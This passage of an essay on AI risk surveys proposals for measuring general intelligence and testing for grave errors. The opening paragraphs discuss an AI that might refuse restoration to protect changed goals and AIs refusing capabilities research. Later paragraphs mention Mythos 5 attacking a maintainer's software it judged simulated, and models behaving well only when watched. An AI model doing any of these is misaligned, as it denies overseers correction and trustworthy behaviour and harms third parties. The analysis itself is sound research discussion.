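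Readers of Salib's shorter version on the Alignment Forum replied that many improvements look safe, such as using faster processors, gathering better information, or making temporary copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform what the AI can do. Another reader suggested improving in small steps and restoring a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it might refuse to be restored.

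Current models don't seem to hold back much from AI research. They understand the risk at least as well as GPT-4 did, yet Claude Opus 5.5 worked on seven of TasteVal's eight AI research problems and refused the other. This is weak evidence against Salib's argument, which is about systems with goals of their own that a successor could threaten. A model that does research because a user asked may have no such goals.

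The comparison with people also counts against Salib's conclusion, because many people who understand the danger are building more capable AI anyway. An AI might reason that if it refused, another company's AI would go ahead. Salib replies that AIs may coordinate better than people. They might be able to inspect each other's code, identical copies could predict each other's choices, and there would be only a few AIs at first. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim similarly hopes that AI systems will listen to reason where people haven't.

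Convenient beliefs are harder to correct. Developers want models that get research done, so training could favour a model that assumes its alignment methods are good enough. More capable systems might see the danger more clearly and agree about it more easily than people do. But Mythos 5 could usually explain the harm when researchers asked, and it still concluded during its attacks that the victim was simulated. An AI could likewise explain the alignment problem very well and still conclude that its own successor is an exception.

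A system that creates a successor with different goals might not get a chance to learn from that mistake. As with the right-hand button, the only conclusive test may be to go ahead, and the successor would have good reason to prevent any correction.

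## How to assess general intelligence

Some mistakes can't be undone, so people want to know what a system can do, and where it will fail, before they rely on it. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how close a machine comes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of the human mind. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's formula, so newer proposals use tests that a real system can take. These differ in what they measure, and a system that makes serious mistakes can still score high on any of them.

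### How fast a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it. With enough practice games or hand-written rules, a program can get very good at chess without being able to learn anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little a system needs in order to get good at something new. In simplified form, its score on a task is

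skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it picked up while practising. If one person needs ten games to reach the same standard at a new card game that another reaches after a thousand, the first has learned more efficiently, unless she already knew a very similar game.

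*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. That doubt seems right, because a quick learner can still use a new skill foolishly.

Chollet also created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6 percent of the second version at $2.20 per puzzle at the end of 2025. A system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 54 percent at $30 per puzzle. Cost matters because a system can sometimes make up for slow learning by using more computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar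 accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline.

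In May 2026, the best models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent later that year. At its maximum effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

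The model scored 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7 percent. The higher score therefore reflects both the model and the software around it.

This is strong evidence that a current model can learn unfamiliar rules at least as efficiently as people. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model makes grave errors. The games always respond to a given action in the same way, each has a definite goal to find, and the only penalty for a reckless move is the extra actions needed to recover. The score also doesn't count how much computing the model does between moves, and the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

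### How many human abilities a system has

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures breadth by scoring ten domains, each worth 10 points. Its list of abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how scores on different mental tests correlate.

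| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, so the table is a poor guide to how today's models would score.

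*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, considers it a strength that psychologists fixed the list of domains in advance, because nobody can then drop a domain that a favourite model fails. But the definition leaves out acting independently and doesn't specify whether a prompt may help the model. Such help matters a lot when testing judgement. Fable 5.2 improved its Auden course as soon as Mollick complained, so it would pass a test only if the complaint was allowed.

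The total can also hide a severe weakness. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system that scored 90 percent overall on their own measure but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Making things up affects only one part of the retrieval domain, so a model could invent facts constantly and lose fewer than ten points.

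Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store memories may reread huge amounts of text every time, and one that can't recall facts reliably may search the web. They think this creates a brittle illusion of generality.

### How a system compares with people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take the opposite view of such aids. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator. A test of memory for historical events, for example, measures only searching if the system can look them up. Both approaches are useful, because people deciding whether to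 deploy a system need to know how well all of it performs, while people repairing it need to know which part failed.

Burnell and colleagues list a different set of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habit. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same tests as the AI system, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The system would then get a percentile for each faculty, but no overall score. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks.

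So far, this is a plan. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say there are large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a hackathon to help create new tests.

The framework is nevertheless the most useful of the four for studying repeated mistakes, because it divides metacognition into parts that researchers could test separately, such as knowing how likely an answer is to be right, noticing an error, and correcting it. When prompted, the agent in Anthropic's shop noticed that its discounts made no sense, but it changed course for a few days at most.

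One weakness of percentiles is that people set the standard. Burgoyne's participants rarely solved the card problems, so a system that got three out of ten right would probably rank far above the median and still be wrong most of the time. The framework also covers only what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues leave its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, for later work. Mythos 5 could usually explain why attacking a stranger's software was wrong, so a test of ability alone might have missed the problem.

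### What a task demands

An average benchmark score doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8 percent on a well-known maths competition, but using that average as a prediction would give it the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict a model's success on each question.

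Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, how unusual a question is, and how much work it involves. A language model rates each question's demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way, then gave the questions to 15 models and worked out each model's level on every scale.

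Suppose a system's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system exceeds the demands on three scales but falls short on the second, so it will probably fail. Comparing averages would suggest success, because the system's average level is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25.

The ADeLe Team trained a program on the ratings to predict whether a model would succeed at a question. The team reports the program's accuracy as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-4o, the program scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks it had never seen. Its weakest result on unseen tasks was 0.73, for a small Llama model. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88 percent accurate on new tasks. This description seems to mistake the measure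 for the share of correct predictions and to use the figure for familiar tasks.

The results are still impressive, and they help settle some disputes. Microsoft explains that the same model can score above 90 percent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 percent on another because the second is far more demanding. But all 15 models are now old, and the method predicts ordinary failures better than rare ones.

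A model's level on a scale is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Two models could both reach level 3, with success rates that fall along standard S-shaped curves as tasks get harder. If the first model's curve is shallow, it might fail 12 percent of tasks at level 1. If the second model's curve is three times as steep, it would fail only about 0.25 percent. They have the same ability score, but nobody should trust the first with easy tasks where a mistake could kill someone.

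| Proposal | What counts | How it is scored | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Efficient learning | Actions needed, compared with people | Computing costs and the harm a bad move would do elsewhere |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Breadth | Sum of ten equal domains | A complete lack of one ability |
| Burnell and colleagues | Abilities relative to people | Percentile for each of ten faculties | Errors that most people also make, and bad tendencies |
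| Zhou and colleagues | Abilities relative to a task | Difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time | Occasional failures on easy tasks |

### Whether one number is enough

The best argument for measuring general intelligence with a single number is that models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

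On this basis, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It assumes that every model has one level of ability and every benchmark has one level of difficulty, and estimates the values that best fit the known scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. The scale has no maximum. A specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

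Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This single dimension captured about half of the variation and left out the rest, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. In people, a single dimension typically captures 40 to 60 percent.

Studies disagree about how many dimensions AI capability has. The ADeLe Team cites two studies from 2023, one that found a single general factor and one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). Epoch's analysis found a second component besides general capability. The number depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include.

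A common factor can also have a different cause in models. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, not because they depend on the same mental ability. Newer language models likewise tend to be better at almost everything because developers keep adding computing power, data and training in many skills at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

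Combining old and new models can produce a strong correlation between abilities that are unrelated within each group. Suppose there are equal numbers of old and new models, and that maths and strategy scores are unrelated within each group, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the new models average 4 points higher on both, each group's average is 2 points from the overall average. The correlation across all the models is then 2² / (2² + 1) = 0.8, even though maths scores wouldn't help you predict strategy scores among the new models.

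Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so this domain contributes nothing to the difference between them. Models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team considers these two beliefs inconsistent. The factors describe how models differ from each other, while people usually call a model jagged because its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours.

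A single number is therefore reasonable for roughly ranking general-purpose models on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks, but it is a poor basis for trusting a model with anything else. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, yet Fable did much better at Epoch's own work.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Even if everyone agreed on which abilities to test, they would still have to decide how to combine the results. For example, profile A might have three excellent scores and one terrible one, while profile B has mediocre scores on everything.

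| | Four scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Profile B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so one very low score lowers it a lot. A ranks ahead on the average but behind on the other two measures.

The right rule depends on how people will use the system. The average is correct if each score is a success rate, every task needs just one of the four abilities, and the four kinds of task are equally common. A would then succeed at 74 tasks in 100 and B at 70.

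If every task needs all four abilities and they fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the scores, about 9 percent for A and 24 percent for B. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as the product. The minimum score makes the most sense when an opponent can choose where to attack, as happened to KataGo.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this idea to the ten-domain scores. It averages over a range of rules that penalise unevenness to different degrees, which gives GPT-5 about 24 percent instead of 57. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with one in a million. With that replacement, the ten domain scores in the table above have a geometric mean of about 15 percent. Replacing the zero with one in a thousand would give 31 percent, so a choice with almost no practical meaning would double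 the score.

### A brilliant discovery or no silly mistakes

Two founders of DeepMind have suggested standards that don't involve adding up scores. One of them, Demis Hassabis, would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in October 2026.

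Training a model only on text from before 1911 and asking it to come up with general relativity would test original thought much better than most exams, because the answer wouldn't be in the training data. Physicists could also check the result, for instance by seeing whether the theory explains a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. But almost no human could pass this test, and a model might fail only because there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on.

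Shane Legg, who developed the universal intelligence formula with Hutter and co-wrote DeepMind's framework, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. In November 2026, he provisionally estimated a 65 percent chance of reaching it before 2028, Digg reported.

Hassabis's test looks at the best thing a system can do, while Legg's standard depends on its weakest ordinary ability, so a system like profile A might pass Hassabis's test and fail Legg's. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of extraordinary ability at its best, but it doesn't show that Claude can do everything an ordinary person can. A system that met Legg's standard could still make every mistake that people typically make, including those behind the card problems and perhaps some behind wars.

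### Testing for grave errors

None of these proposals was designed to measure how often a capable system will do something ruinous. Such an assessment would have to measure how much harm failures cause as well as how often they happen. Suppose one system fails at 5 percent of its tasks and each failure costs $100, while another fails at only 0.1 percent but each failure costs $1 million. The first loses an average of $5 per task and the second loses $1,000, even though it fails much less often.

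Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If a system behaves well in 25 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. These estimates hold only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. Thousands of ordinary games of Go hadn't exposed KataGo's blind spot. Testers therefore also need to search deliberately for the worst case, and to keep searching after developers fix what they find.

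Long tasks need their own tests. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if its errors are independent. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, that chance rises to 90 percent. A test made up of short questions would miss most of this difference. The research group METR measures task length by the time a person would need, and estimates the length at which a model's success rate falls to half. This helps track progress, but a 50 percent success rate is far too low for work where failure is disastrous. The ADeLe Team also argues that task length predicts success better when combined with other demands.

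A longer test also gives a system time to learn from its mistakes, or to repeat them. In July 2026 Mantell and Stewart introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and reported that the models struggled to do so. The test predates GPT-6, and Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer models may do better. For grave errors, it would be most informative to see whether a model that has made one repeats it a week later in a slightly different situation.

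Unfamiliar settings are harder to test because they become familiar once they appear in a benchmark. Private questions help, and so do new versions of old questions, such as the Alice puzzle with different relatives. The tests should also include open-ended problems with no single goal to find, which ARC-AGI-3 lacks. The model must not be able to tell that it is being tested. Mythos 5 attacked a maintainer it thought was simulated, and a model could also behave well only because it thinks someone is watching.

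Calibration affects how much harm the remaining errors do. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, gets 50 wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain. If 45 of the errors are among those 100, people who check them carefully can reduce the errors from 50 to five. If an equally accurate model marks 100 decisions at random, the same amount of checking will catch only about five errors. Testers would need to measure calibration separately on the tasks where mistakes matter most, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on those tasks. KataGo usually judges a game of Go very well, yet it was often confident of winning until just before it lost its ring of stones.
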